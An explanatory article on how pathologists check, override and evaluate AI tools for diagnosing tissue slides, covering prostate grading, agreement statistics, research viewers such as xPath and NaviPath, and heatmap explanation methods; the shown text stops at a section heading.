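# AI assistance in pathology: how pathologists check it, override it and test whether it helps

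## How a tissue slide becomes a diagnosis, and what AI adds

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue, usually in slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on glass slides. A scan or blood test can raise the suspicion of cancer, but for most cancers the diagnosis comes from a pathologist's reading of the slide. Pathologists have used microscopes for more than a century, and many laboratories now also scan their slides, which allows software to analyse the images. AI tools mark suspicious areas, count cells, propose a cancer grade or draft a description. A pathologist then accepts, changes or rejects the output and signs the report.

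Prostate biopsies are the best running example because pathology AI is most advanced there. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (Fathima, Narendran and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the large number of biopsies and to a grading system that hospitals share. Together these gave developers large collections of comparable slides.

### One biopsy, from needle to treatment meeting

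A man in England with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen in his blood will normally have an MRI scan and then, if the scan looks suspicious, a biopsy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which tests and treatments are worth their cost, describes the usual route in *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). A clinician passes a hollow needle through the skin behind the scrotum and samples six to eight sites in the prostate, aiming up to four cores at anything suspicious on the MRI. A core is a thread of tissue about a millimetre wide and perhaps fifteen long. It goes straight into formalin, which preserves the structure of the cells.

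Laboratory staff set the cores in paraffin wax, cut very thin sections and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Prostate cores curl and break easily, so some tissue can be missing or out of focus before anyone looks at it. A scanner then photographs the slide piece by piece and stitches the pieces into a whole-slide image. Li (2026), in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a typical file size of 1 to 3 gigabytes at 40× magnification, so viewing software loads only the part on the screen, as an online map does. One patient produces several such files. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,613 cases at three NHS hospitals and counted at least 14,000 slides, or nearly nine per case.

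The pathologist starts at low magnification to see how the glands are arranged. Benign prostate glands tend to be large, with folded edges and plenty of space between them. Small round glands crowded together, or squeezed between the benign ones, are a reason to zoom in. At high magnification, the pathologist checks individual cells for enlarged nuclei and prominent nucleoli (dark spots inside the nucleus), which suggest cancer.

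When that isn't enough, the laboratory can run immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain that uses antibodies to show a particular protein. Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands lose. If a stain for basal-cell proteins shows none around a suspicious gland, that supports a diagnosis of cancer but doesn't prove it, because some benign glands also stain patchily. The pathologist can also ask a colleague. If the suspicious area is still too small or ambiguous, the report may say atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), which means suspicious but not sufficient to diagnose cancer. A patient with ASAP may face more blood tests or another biopsy.

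If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it. The Gleason system sorts cancerous glands by their architecture. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4 they fuse, form poorly or take on a sieve-like look that pathologists call cribriform. In pattern 5 the cells have mostly stopped making glands at all. The Gleason score of a biopsy adds the most extensive pattern to the worst of the others, and the Grade Group turns the sum into a five-step scale:

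| Gleason score | Grade Group |
|---|---|
| 3+3=6 | 1 |
| 3+4=7 | 2 |
| 4+3=7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 or 10 | 5 |

The report also gives the number of cores with cancer on each side, the longest stretch of tumour, and whether cancer has grown along a nerve (perineural invasion). Specialists meet to decide what to offer the patient, based on the report, the MRI and the blood test. If the cancer is confined to the prostate, they may offer surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and hold off treatment. A difference of one Grade Group can change which option a patient is offered.

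### How many laboratories scan, and how many use AI

Most of these steps need no scanner, and Fathima and colleagues note that pathologists in most institutions still diagnose directly at the microscope. Digital diagnosis is much more common in England. According to NICE, 25 of England's 27 pathology networks have begun digital reporting and about 80% of acute and specialist hospital trusts use scans for primary diagnosis, though only about 51 trusts report more than half their cases that way. In the United States, a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders found that 26% of practices digitise slides and 15% use the scans for primary diagnosis, according to the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026). *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology* reports that 10% of survey participants in Jordan used digital pathology in routine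 diagnosis.

Figures for AI are scarcer. NICE lists eight AI products for prostate biopsies and marks five as in NHS use, but this doesn't show how many cases go through them. At least two of the three hospitals that Browning and colleagues studied have adopted AI assistance for routine prostate diagnosis. NICE is still appraising whether the NHS should pay for these products and is due to publish guidance in April 2027. In the United States, pathology made up less than 0.5% of the AI medical devices that regulators had approved by December 2024, compared with 76% for radiology, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*.

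General chatbots have spread without any such approval, but not widely. Wang (2026), in *Chinese Pathologists’ Adoption of Large Language Models*, surveyed 339 pathologists, of whom 248 had heard of large language models and 64 had used one. Those who had used one rated the models' clinical applications more cautiously than those who hadn't.

### Why experts disagree, and how to put a number on it

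Fathima and colleagues credit the Gleason system with making prostate grading relatively consistent, but that consistency is limited because glands vary continuously and the system divides them into classes. A poorly formed gland of pattern 4 can look just like a well-formed gland of pattern 3 that the blade caught at its edge. Grade Groups 2 and 3 differ in whether pattern 4 fills less or more than half the tumour, which pathologists usually estimate by eye. Atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) is even harder to apply consistently as a category. Browning and colleagues say that it "lacks clear criteria", and it made up between 2.9% and 9.2% of cases in their study, depending on the hospital and study phase.

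Raw agreement flatters any pair of readers. Suppose two pathologists each call 60% of biopsies cancer, purely at random. They'd still agree on 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For Gleason scoring, Browning and colleagues cite kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists. Their own study pathologists reached 0.63 in an exercise before the AI came in. Between the software and the pathologists, kappa for Grade Group was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at another, which is roughly how well two generalists agree.

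Most of those mismatches were by a single Grade Group. Only 7% of the malignant cases at one hospital and 13% at the other differed by more than that. Plain kappa counts all mismatches equally, while weighted kappa penalises larger ones more heavily and usually comes out higher. Fathima and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.862 for AI Gleason grading in a public competition with about 11,000 slides. Comparing that figure directly with the 0.51 would make the competition models look far better than the evidence shows, because the two are on different scales.

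Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers score a reader against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct for each case. The reader could be a pathologist, an AI tool or a pathologist using one. In this invented example, 60 of 100 biopsies are cancer by the reference standard.

| | Reference standard: cancer | Reference standard: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
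| Reader calls cancer | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Reader calls benign | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader catches, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign cases the reader calls benign, here 36 of 40, also 90%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of benign calls that are truly benign, here 36 of 42, or 86%. The reader and the reference standard agree on 90 of the 100 cases, and chance would give about 52, so kappa is 0.79.

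When a tool finds nothing, the pathologist cares about its NPV, which depends heavily on how common cancer is. If only 10 of the 100 biopsies contain cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the reader misses one cancer and correctly clears 81 benign biopsies, for an NPV of 99%. In the year Browning and colleagues audited, between 55% and 76% of prostate biopsies at the three hospitals in their study were malignant, so an NPV from a population with little cancer would be misleading there.

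Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per slide or per patient. If a tool has 90% specificity per slide and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly clears all nine slides of a benign case is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. Sensitivity is higher per patient when there are several cancerous slides, because the tool needs to flag only one of them to classify the patient correctly.

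The reference standard in Browning and colleagues' study is open to some doubt because it was the final signed diagnosis, which the pathologist had reached with the AI output in view. Whenever a pathologist deferred to the software, the software was counted as correct. The study didn't use expert panels because convening them would have delayed patients' reports. It also grouped atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) with cancer, which lowered the software's negative predictive value to between 77% and 83% in one phase. Nine of the software's eleven misses in that phase were ASAP, and whether those were errors depends on how much one trusts ASAP as a diagnostic category.

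In *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis*, the protocol for the evidence review behind NICE's appraisal, Brazzelli and Boyers (2026) do not set a reference standard in advance but accept whichever one each study used. The most quoted accuracy figures for AI in pathology, a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 93.3%, come from a meta-analysis of 100 studies. Fathima and colleagues note its high heterogeneity and moderate to high risk of bias.

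### From tiles to a prediction

A whole-slide image is far too large for a neural network to process at once, so a slide-level model (one that gives a single answer for the whole slide) typically works in stages.

The software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into tiles, often 256 pixels on a side. A pathology foundation model then converts each tile into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarises its appearance. Tiles with similar tissue get similar vectors. Developers train the foundation model on a huge number of slides, without using diagnoses. In one common method, they crop and recolour the same tile in two ways and adjust the network until both versions yield nearly the same vector, with safeguards to stop it from giving every tile the same vector. Prov-GigaPath was trained on 1.3 billion tiles, and Virchow on nearly 1.5 million H&E slides (Sevim,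 Hajar and Sonawane, 2026).

A much smaller model combines the vectors. In a common design, it takes a weighted average, $z = \sum_i a_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector of tile $i$ and $a_i$ its attention weight, and turns $z$ into a probability of cancer. Developers can train this part on a few thousand slides from a hospital archive, using the diagnosis in each old report as the label, so nobody has to outline the tumours. However, the training data then don't include where on the slide the cancer was. A model can learn to predict the correct label from the tumour itself or from something that happens to accompany tumours in that archive, such as a surgeon's ink. Products that draw outlines often avoid this problem by training on regions that pathologists marked by hand, which is far more expensive.

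At 40×, each pixel in a scan covers about a quarter of a micrometre, so one section of a core 15 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide is 60,000 by 4,000 pixels, or about 3,700 tiles. A section from a surgical specimen, 20 by 15 millimetres, comes to more than 70,000 tiles. A pathologist who spent two seconds on each tile of the core section would need two hours, and a nine-slide case would take more than two working days. Pathologists can look over all the tissue on a slide, and do so every day at low magnification, but no one can check each of the thousands of vectors and weights behind a prediction.

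### What the tools produce, and what a check involves

How much work it takes to check an AI tool's output depends on the kind of output. A detected region is the easiest to check. The tool outlines a few glands, and the pathologist zooms in and can often judge them in seconds. But this checks only what the tool marked. Somebody has to look at the rest of the slide to find what it missed.

Counts and measurements include the number of dividing cells, the percentage of cells that stain for a protein, and the length of tumour in a core. Pathologists can check them by recounting one area, looking at the unmarked cells as well as the marked ones. Software produces very repeatable results. Fathima and colleagues list a study of Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells, with an agreement coefficient of 0.98 for AI scoring and 0.65 for pathologists. Repeatable counts can still be wrong in the same way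 every time, for instance if the software includes inflammatory cells. Pathologists also differ on whether tumour length should include benign tissue between two spots of cancer in a core, so a measurement is hard to check without knowing which rule the software applies.

A grade is harder to check, because the pathologist has to see which glands the tool assigned to each pattern, and in what proportions, and then decide whether it placed the borderline ones correctly. Some products help with this. DeepDx Prostate, as NICE describes it, colours the tissue by Gleason pattern and reports the proportions. But no stain can confirm pattern 4, so the only outside check is another pathologist, and the kappas above show how well pathologists agree. When Browning and colleagues surveyed eight pathologists at the end of their study, all eight were comfortable with the AI output in general, but only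 five found the Gleason output easy to interpret.

A slide label is a single verdict, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A pathologist can confirm a positive label by finding one convincing focus of cancer, but checking a negative label means examining all the tissue on the slide, which is the work the label might have saved. Yet the same eight pathologists ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis, when it flags nothing, as its most useful function. Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists still examine all the tissue.

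A written description can make many claims at once. For example, "Small crowded glands with prominent nucleoli, consistent with adenocarcinoma" contains an observation about architecture, another about nuclei, and a diagnosis inferred from both. The pathologist has to separate these claims and find the tissue relevant to each one.

According to *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*, no single AI tool can yet help with every element of a breast cancer report. So a pathologist may have several tools open on one case, each with its own kind of output.

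### Tracing, testing and overriding

NICE's scope says only that transparency and explainability "may be a desirable feature" of these products. The wording is vague, and it's hard to tell whether a tool is transparent or explainable. Three narrower requirements are easier to apply.

A finding is *traceable* if the pathologist can locate the particular tissue it is based on and view it at a magnification high enough to judge. An outlined gland is traceable, but a probability of 0.93 for the whole slide is not traceable on its own, however accurate the model. Tracing shows the pathologist what to look at, but a traceable finding can easily be wrong.

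A finding is *testable* if some other evidence could count against it. That evidence can come from IHC, a deeper section from the same wax block, a recount or a colleague's opinion. A test's value depends on how independent it is. A second AI model trained on the same slides may repeat the first one's mistakes. A colleague who knows the first pathologist's opinion is a weaker check than one who doesn't, and in Browning and colleagues' study, as in ordinary practice, the second pathologist could see it. In one of their cases, a pathologist had noticed a tiny focus, thought it was probably benign and was considering IHC. The pathologist expected the AI to mark the spot as suspicious, which would support the request for the stain. The AI did mark it, and the final diagnosis was a Grade Group 1 cancer.

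A finding is *overridable* if the pathologist can reject or change it and everything that depends on it updates to match. If the pathologist deletes a false outline but the tumour length in the draft report stays the same, the error remains and is harder to spot. According to NICE, DeepDx Prostate can recalculate its measurements as the user edits the annotations. An override can also come too late. Ibex Prostate can order IHC automatically for suspicious or difficult areas, which may save a day of waiting, but if the pathologist then opens the case and finds the area plainly benign, overruling the finding won't undo the stain.

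## Interfaces that lead from a finding back to the tissue

A viewer can link an AI finding to the tissue behind it. The pathologist clicks on a grade to see the counts that produced it, then clicks on a count to see the cells. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has built three research prototypes of this kind, called Impetus, xPath and NaviPath. The group tested each one itself, with 8 to 15 participants.

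### Steering an image search

SMILY, an earlier tool from Google, let pathologists steer a model without retraining it. It searches past cases for images that resemble the one on the screen and shows their diagnoses. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. Three pathologists helped design it over several months. They wanted to see similar images from several diagnoses, to be sure they hadn't overlooked one. They also wanted to decide what counted as similar, because a search might match on inflammation when they cared about a single gland.

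SMILY turns each image into a vector of 128 numbers and returns the images whose vectors are closest. The pathologist can change the search in three ways. Cropping the image limits the search to one region. Pinning a few good results replaces the original vector with the average of theirs. Sliders add or remove a concept, such as fused glands. To make a slider, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained the concept, and a simple classifier found the direction $V_c$ that separates those images from others. Moving the slider by an amount $s$ changes the search vector $q$ to

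$$q' = q + sV_c$$

and SMILY looks for the nearest images again. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction.

Twelve pathologists then each read six prostate images on which colleagues had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a plain ranked list. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and reported less effort with it (2.8 against 3.3). They also trusted SMILY more. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate with both tools, though with 36 readings per tool, only a large difference would have shown up.

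The pathologists also used the controls to work out whether they or the model had made a mistake. One began to doubt their own reading when the search kept returning a precancerous change they hadn't seen in the image. Participants cropped out whatever they thought was skewing the results and searched again. But adjusting a search until the results agree with your reading doesn't test that reading. Cai and colleagues raise this risk of confirmation bias, and one participant worried about pushing the sliders too hard. With the fused-glands slider at its maximum, the search returned some images of benign supporting tissue, because the small dots in that tissue resemble heavily fused glands.

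### Where to look first, and what to make of the rest

Unlike SMILY, which starts from an image the pathologist has already chosen, Impetus helps the pathologist choose one. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) designed Impetus with a pathologist who described navigating a huge slide as a major difficulty (*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*).

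Tumour usually fills only a small part of a node, so Impetus looks for tiles whose feature vectors are unlike the rest. It draws yellow boxes around the two largest clusters of unusual tiles. The pathologist can label a box as tumour or normal, or draw new boxes, and a small classifier retrains on those labels. A second display colours the slide by the predicted probability of tumour.

Impetus does more by itself when its confidence is higher. At high confidence it marks the slide as diagnosed, but the pathologist can reopen it and change the result. At medium confidence it fills in the diagnosis box and waits for the pathologist to confirm. At low confidence it shows the plain slide.

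Eight pathologists from UCLA, with 1 to 43 years of experience, diagnosed 12 slides with Impetus and 4 with a basic viewer. The basic viewer served only as a point of comparison, and the results come from observations and interviews, not accuracy scores. The pathologists almost always looked first at the yellow boxes the software had drawn. They liked having somewhere to start, but even knowing that the boxes marked "visual outliers", they often couldn't tell why the software had picked a particular region. One noticed that it had boxed some fat. Gu and colleagues suggest letting the pathologist click on a box to compare it with tissue that the software passed over.

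The tissue outside the boxes caused more trouble. "Am I supposed to assume the rest of it is normal?" one participant asked. When the boxes held no tumour, Impetus gave no further guidance. Participants quickly accepted its confident diagnoses of large metastases, but when it called a slide negative, they still examined the whole slide by hand, as checking a negative label requires. It isn't clear how a negative slide could reach high confidence, because the published rules require the model to score more than 200 tiles as tumour. Impetus was also poor at finding small metastases, which the pathologists most wanted help with. They could find large ones quickly without it.

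### From a grade down to a single cell

Meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour in adults, suits a traceable display because it is graded by written rules. Before designing xPath, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021) interviewed four neuropathologists with an average of 21 years' experience. A case usually has 8 to 12 H&E slides and can take several hours to grade. The rules require a count of mitoses (dividing cells) in ten consecutive high-power fields (single views at ×400 magnification), but they don't specify which ten. They also refer to prominent nucleoli without defining how large a nucleolus must be to count as prominent. Senior pathologists already oversee trainees who examine a case first, and in xPath the software takes the trainee's role.

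It follows the 2007 World Health Organization criteria. Four to 19 mitoses in ten consecutive fields make a meningioma Grade II, and 20 or more make it Grade III. Other findings can also raise the grade. For example, brain invasion is enough for Grade II, and so are any three features from a list of five that includes dead tissue and unusually crowded cells.

At the top of the screen, xPath shows a suggested grade and the eight criteria it assesses, with an arrow pointing to the one that decided the grade. Clicking on the mitosis count opens a list of small images, one per suspected mitosis, each with the model's probability and a heatmap of the pixels that influenced it. Clicking on an image moves the slide viewer to that cell and outlines the cell and the field around it. The pathologist can approve the cell, decline it or mark it as uncertain, or overrule a whole criterion, and the count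 and grade then update. xPath can also find the block of ten fields with the most mitoses, so that two pathologists count in the same place.

Suppose xPath proposes Grade III and the arrow points to a count of 20 mitoses. The pathologist opens the list and finds 19 of them convincing. The twentieth has a small, dark nucleus with a ragged outline, and its probability is 0.80, just above the model's cut-off of 0.78. Several inflammatory cells lie nearby, and one participant in the xPath study suspected the model of mistaking such cells for mitoses. The pathologist opens a second slide stained for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, and sees no staining there. This isn't conclusive, because the two slides usually come from different sections of the tissue and the cell may not be on both. But together with the cell's appearance, it is enough for the pathologist to decline the cell. The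 count drops to 19 and the grade to II, as long as nothing else supports Grade III.

Some dividing cells also should not be counted. *Computer-Aided Assessment of Melanocytic Lesions by Means of a Mitosis Algorithm*, a study of pigmented skin lesions, warns pathologists that real mitoses in inflammatory cells can be mistaken for mitoses in the lesion itself.

Stopping at a count of 19 also risks undergrading the tumour, since a single missed mitosis would make it Grade III again. One xPath participant who reached 19 kept searching, found five more mitoses and graded the tumour III. Finding missed mitoses means going back over the tissue, which is more work than the single click needed to decline a doubtful cell.

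The study had 12 participants from three medical centres, eight of them residents. Each graded one case in a plain viewer and between one and four cases in xPath. They got 7 of 12 grades right with the viewer and 17 of 20 with xPath. This large difference could be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.12, even if every grading is treated as independent. Participants took 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 77 seconds longer than with the viewer. They kept their usual routine and also checked the AI's evidence, but still rated xPath as much less effort.

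All three errors with xPath happened because the software missed a feature and the participant, busy checking what it had found, missed it too. "I got caught up in looking at the boxes," one of these participants said. Each test case had only one H&E slide with two pieces of tissue about 7.5 millimetres across, so participants had far less unmarked tissue to search than they would in practice.

### Arranging the search by magnification

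NaviPath deals with the search itself. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, watched six pathology professionals look for mitoses. They scanned the slide at low magnification, picked areas where the cells were crowded and zoomed in on those. None examined the whole slide at ×400, which would take about 625 fields, since each field covers 0.16 of the slide's roughly 100 square millimetres. At high magnification they slowed down and tended to lose their place, because one part of a tumour looks much like another.

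NaviPath's boxes come in three sizes. The largest are about 2.5 millimetres across and visible on the whole slide. Double-clicking one zooms in to show boxes the size of a single field, which contain boxes around individual cells. The boxes are numbered by importance, and markers at the edge of the screen let the user jump to distant ones. Three sliders control how much the ranking depends on cell density, the estimated likelihood of finding dividing cells, and the number of mitoses the model detects. A fourth adjusts the software's sensitivity.

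In the tests, most participants turned the sensitivity up and left the other sliders where they had first set them. Moving those sliders sometimes changed nothing, and participants couldn't tell why. They rated the edge markers the least useful feature. One participant pointed out that jumping around the slide doesn't fit a guideline that asks for ten consecutive fields.

Fifteen people from five medical centres took part, 13 of them residents. Each assessed one scan of a canine breast tumour by hand and a different one with NaviPath. By hand, they found on average 18% of the mitoses, and 40% of the cells they reported were real mitoses. With NaviPath, the figures rose to 61% and 78%. The model alone reached 51% and 64%, but the difference between the model and people using NaviPath wasn't statistically significant. Gu and colleagues scored the model only in the areas that each participant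 had visited with NaviPath, so its figures exclude any mitoses it missed elsewhere.

Participants did better with NaviPath mainly because the fields they visited with it had about seven times as many mitoses as the fields they chose by hand. On one slide, three participants working by hand all skipped a piece of tissue in the corner that had a cluster of mitoses, while two of three others who used NaviPath examined it. Software that misses some findings can therefore still help people miss fewer. NaviPath didn't save time, though. Participants spent 13 minutes 8 seconds per scan with it and 10 minutes 27 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

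### Why rejecting false alarms isn't enough

A pathologist who goes through every box will see every false alarm, but a missed mitosis has no box and so looks like the rest of the unmarked tissue. How much this matters depends on where the developers set the model's threshold. Gu and colleagues give NaviPath's error rates at two settings. For a slide with 100 mitoses, those rates work out roughly as follows.

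| | Default threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mitoses found | 65 | 85 |
| Mitoses missed | 35 | 15 |
| False alarms | 27 | 308 |
| Boxes to check | 92 | 393 |

At the default threshold, the software would report 92 mitoses, which is close to the true count because its false alarms nearly offset its misses. A pathologist who rejects all 27 false alarms but adds none of the missed mitoses is left with 65. Checking that only rejects cells can therefore make the total less accurate. In a meningioma with 24 mitoses in its ten fields, a detector with the same error rates would count about 22, which gives the correct Grade III. Removing the false alarms would lower the count to about 16 and the grade to II.

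All three wrong grades with xPath were too low, which fits this pattern. However, four of the five wrong grades with the plain viewer were also too low, so people undercount without AI as well.

*A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) separately measures two kinds of harm from LitePath, a model that helps to tell whether a lung cancer started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere. Four pathologists read the cases with and without it. The study counts an "AI-induced missed positive" when a reader recognised a metastasis without the AI but called it a primary cancer with the AI. It counts the opposite change, from a correct diagnosis of primary cancer to a wrong diagnosis of metastasis, separately, whereas an overall accuracy figure would combine the two.

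### What it costs to look for misses

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Participants in both the xPath and NaviPath studies preferred extra false alarms to misses, because they could dismiss a false alarm quickly. But in the table above, finding 20 more mitoses means checking about 300 more boxes, which takes ten minutes per slide at two seconds each. The study of pigmented skin lesions concluded that its algorithm, developed mainly for breast cancer, raised too many false alarms to be practical unless someone corrected them first.

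In *Rapid Assisted Visual Search*, Lindvall and Lundström (2021) built a tool that lets pathologists quickly review an imperfect model's suggestions. They report that six pathologists needed less time with it, without any loss of quality.

Gu and colleagues propose in the Impetus paper that the software still show the five most suspicious regions of each slide that the AI classifies as negative. This adds little work, since the pathologist checks five places however large the slide is. It would catch tumour that scored just below the threshold, but not tumour that the model scored as plainly normal. The study didn't test the idea.

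Some software also lets the pathologist direct it to an area it has ignored. NaviPath doesn't, so users have to examine such areas by themselves. *PathAgent* (2025) describes a system that does. It examines a slide in steps, choosing regions and describing them, and a pathologist can intervene at any point to select a region, correct a description or change the magnification. The more often pathologists intervened, the more accurate its answers became. This result measures how well experts can correct the software, but gives little evidence about whether it helps them.

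Another option is for the pathologist to look first. After their study, NaviPath's designers suggested that doctors form an impression of the whole image before turning to the AI. *iSight* (2026) reports a test that used this order for immunohistochemistry. Eight pathologists, half of them residents, each assessed 200 images for the location, strength and extent of the stain. They saw the AI's answer only after giving their own, and then decided whether to change theirs. With this order, the AI's boxes can't draw attention away from the rest of the tissue before the pathologist has looked at it. But the pathologist has to do a full unaided reading, which is a modest amount of work for a single image and much more for a prostate case with nine slides.

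Misses are much easier to catch when there is little tissue to search. In *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, 24 readers counted mitoses in 140 high-power fields that the researchers had already selected. With AI, 21 of them found more mitoses, 13 made fewer false identifications, and most worked faster. A reader can quickly look over a whole field, including the parts the AI left unmarked. But the study did not test how readers choose fields, which is a large part of the job.

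### Newer systems and larger studies

Simmat, Guichard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, tested a viewer that finds the invasive cancer on a slide, detects mitoses and highlights the areas of 2 square millimetres where they are most concentrated. The pathologist reviews those areas and assigns a score. On 50 routine specimens from a French hospital, the kappas for agreement between pathologists rose from 0.378 and 0.457 without AI to 0.629 and 0.726 with it.

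The detector behind this tool is surprisingly weak. In an earlier test it found only 43.8% of the mitoses that experts had marked, and only 27.6% of its detections matched a marked mitosis. Simmat and colleagues argue that the experts' marks are themselves unreliable, which is plausible given how often pathologists disagree about mitoses. Another likely reason the tool works anyway is that a detector that misses about the same share of mitoses everywhere can still identify the area with the most. The pathologist then counts in that small area, where missed cells are easier to spot. But a detector that misses more in some parts of a slide, for example where the stain is pale, could send every pathologist to the same wrong area, and they would agree on a wrong result. Simmat and colleagues report that accuracy also improved, so this probably wasn't common in their sample.

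Much larger reader studies exist, but they don't necessarily test viewers with this much detail. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) collected 3,824 readings of breast cases with and without a model called BRAVE, more than a hundred times as many readings as in the xPath study. It found that pathologists performed better, felt more confident and worked faster with the model. BRAVE showed them a probability and a heatmap. A pathologist can use the heatmap to find the tissue that mattered and can disregard the probability, but has no list of cells or criteria to correct.

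## Explaining what the model responded to

A heatmap on a slide looks much like the outlines in xPath or NaviPath, but those outlines mark things that developers trained the software to find, such as dividing cells. A slide-level model learns only from the diagnosis of the whole slide, so anyone who wants to know which tissue influenced its output has to work backwards through its calculation. The several methods for doing this often produce heatmaps that highlight different parts of the same slide.

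The most common explanation is the attention map, which colours each tile by the weight the model gave it. Developers still present these maps as showing which tiles were important to the model's output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that its model's maps "localize diagnostically critical features". That may be true of this model, but an attention map can't show it, because the map leaves out half of the calculation.

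### What an attention map leaves out

In attention pooling, a small network gives each tile vector $h_k$ a number $e_k$, and the model turns these numbers into weights:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Every weight is positive, and together they sum to 1. The slide vector is $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$, as before. In the simplest models, the last step multiplies each entry of $z$ by a fixed number and adds up the results, giving a score $S = w \cdot z$. Say that a score above zero means cancer. Then

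$$S = \sum_k a_k (w \cdot h_k) = \sum_k a_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score that tile $k$ would get on its own. An attention map shows the $a_k$ and leaves out the $s_k$. Here is a slide with only three tiles:

| Tile | Weight | Tile score for cancer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | 0.58 |

The model classifies this slide as cancer because of tile 2. Tile 1 is by far the brightest on the map, but it counts slightly against cancer. A pathologist who zooms in on tile 1 and sees benign glands may conclude that the model is wrong and dismiss a correct result.

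Because the weights always sum to 1, even a slide with no cancer has a brightest tile. The prostate core section described earlier has about 3,700 tiles, so the average weight is below 0.0003, and viewers generally have to stretch the colour scale to make any difference visible. As a result, the same red can represent very different weights on two slides.

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, built a toy version of the problem from sets of handwritten digits. A set was labelled positive if it contained more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9. An attention-pooling model learned this rule almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its attention weights were still nearly useless for telling which digits counted towards a positive label and which counted against it. They scored 0.45 on a scale where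 random numbers scored 0.42 and a relevance method scored 0.91.

### Dividing the score among the tiles

If the last step is linear, as in the example, colouring each tile by its contribution, $a_k s_k$, solves the problem exactly. But many slide models have further layers, and transformers mix information between tiles before they pool it, so there is no single product to display for each tile.

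Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Hense and colleagues adapted to slide models, handles these cases. It starts from the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $r_j$ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, r_j$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the part of unit $j$'s input that came from unit $i$. At an attention step, the method treats the weights as constants. For the three tiles above it gives −0.07, 0.60 and 0.05, the same as the table. The relevances add up to the model's output, and a negative value means that the tile counted against it.

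One of their slides came from a head and neck tumour infected with human papillomavirus (HPV), which affects prognosis and treatment. The model wrongly called it HPV-negative. On the relevance map, the edge of the tumour counted towards infection and the inside counted more strongly against it. The attention map didn't separate the two areas. A pathologist looked at the edge and found densely packed lymphocytes, a known sign of HPV that is not always present. So the model had responded to a real sign of infection, but the inside of the tumour outweighed it. A pathologist who saw this could reasonably ask for a stain or a molecular test for HPV.

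A simpler method gives the model one tile at a time, as if that tile were the whole slide, and records the score. For the three tiles, the scores are −0.1, 3 and 0.5. This method needs a separate run of the model for every tile, often more than 10,000 on one slide, and it leaves out the effect of the other tiles. On the HPV slide, every tile scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own, even though the model's score for the whole slide was close to zero. A third method, integrated gradients, changes a neutral input into the real one in small steps and adds up how much each tile's change moves the output.

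Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that detailed methods like these can take hours per slide. Hense and colleagues save much of that time by tracing the score back only as far as the tile vectors, without going through the foundation model. The resulting map can be no finer than one tile, which for the tiles described earlier is a square about 64 micrometres across that can hold dozens of cells.

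### Deleting tiles to test a map

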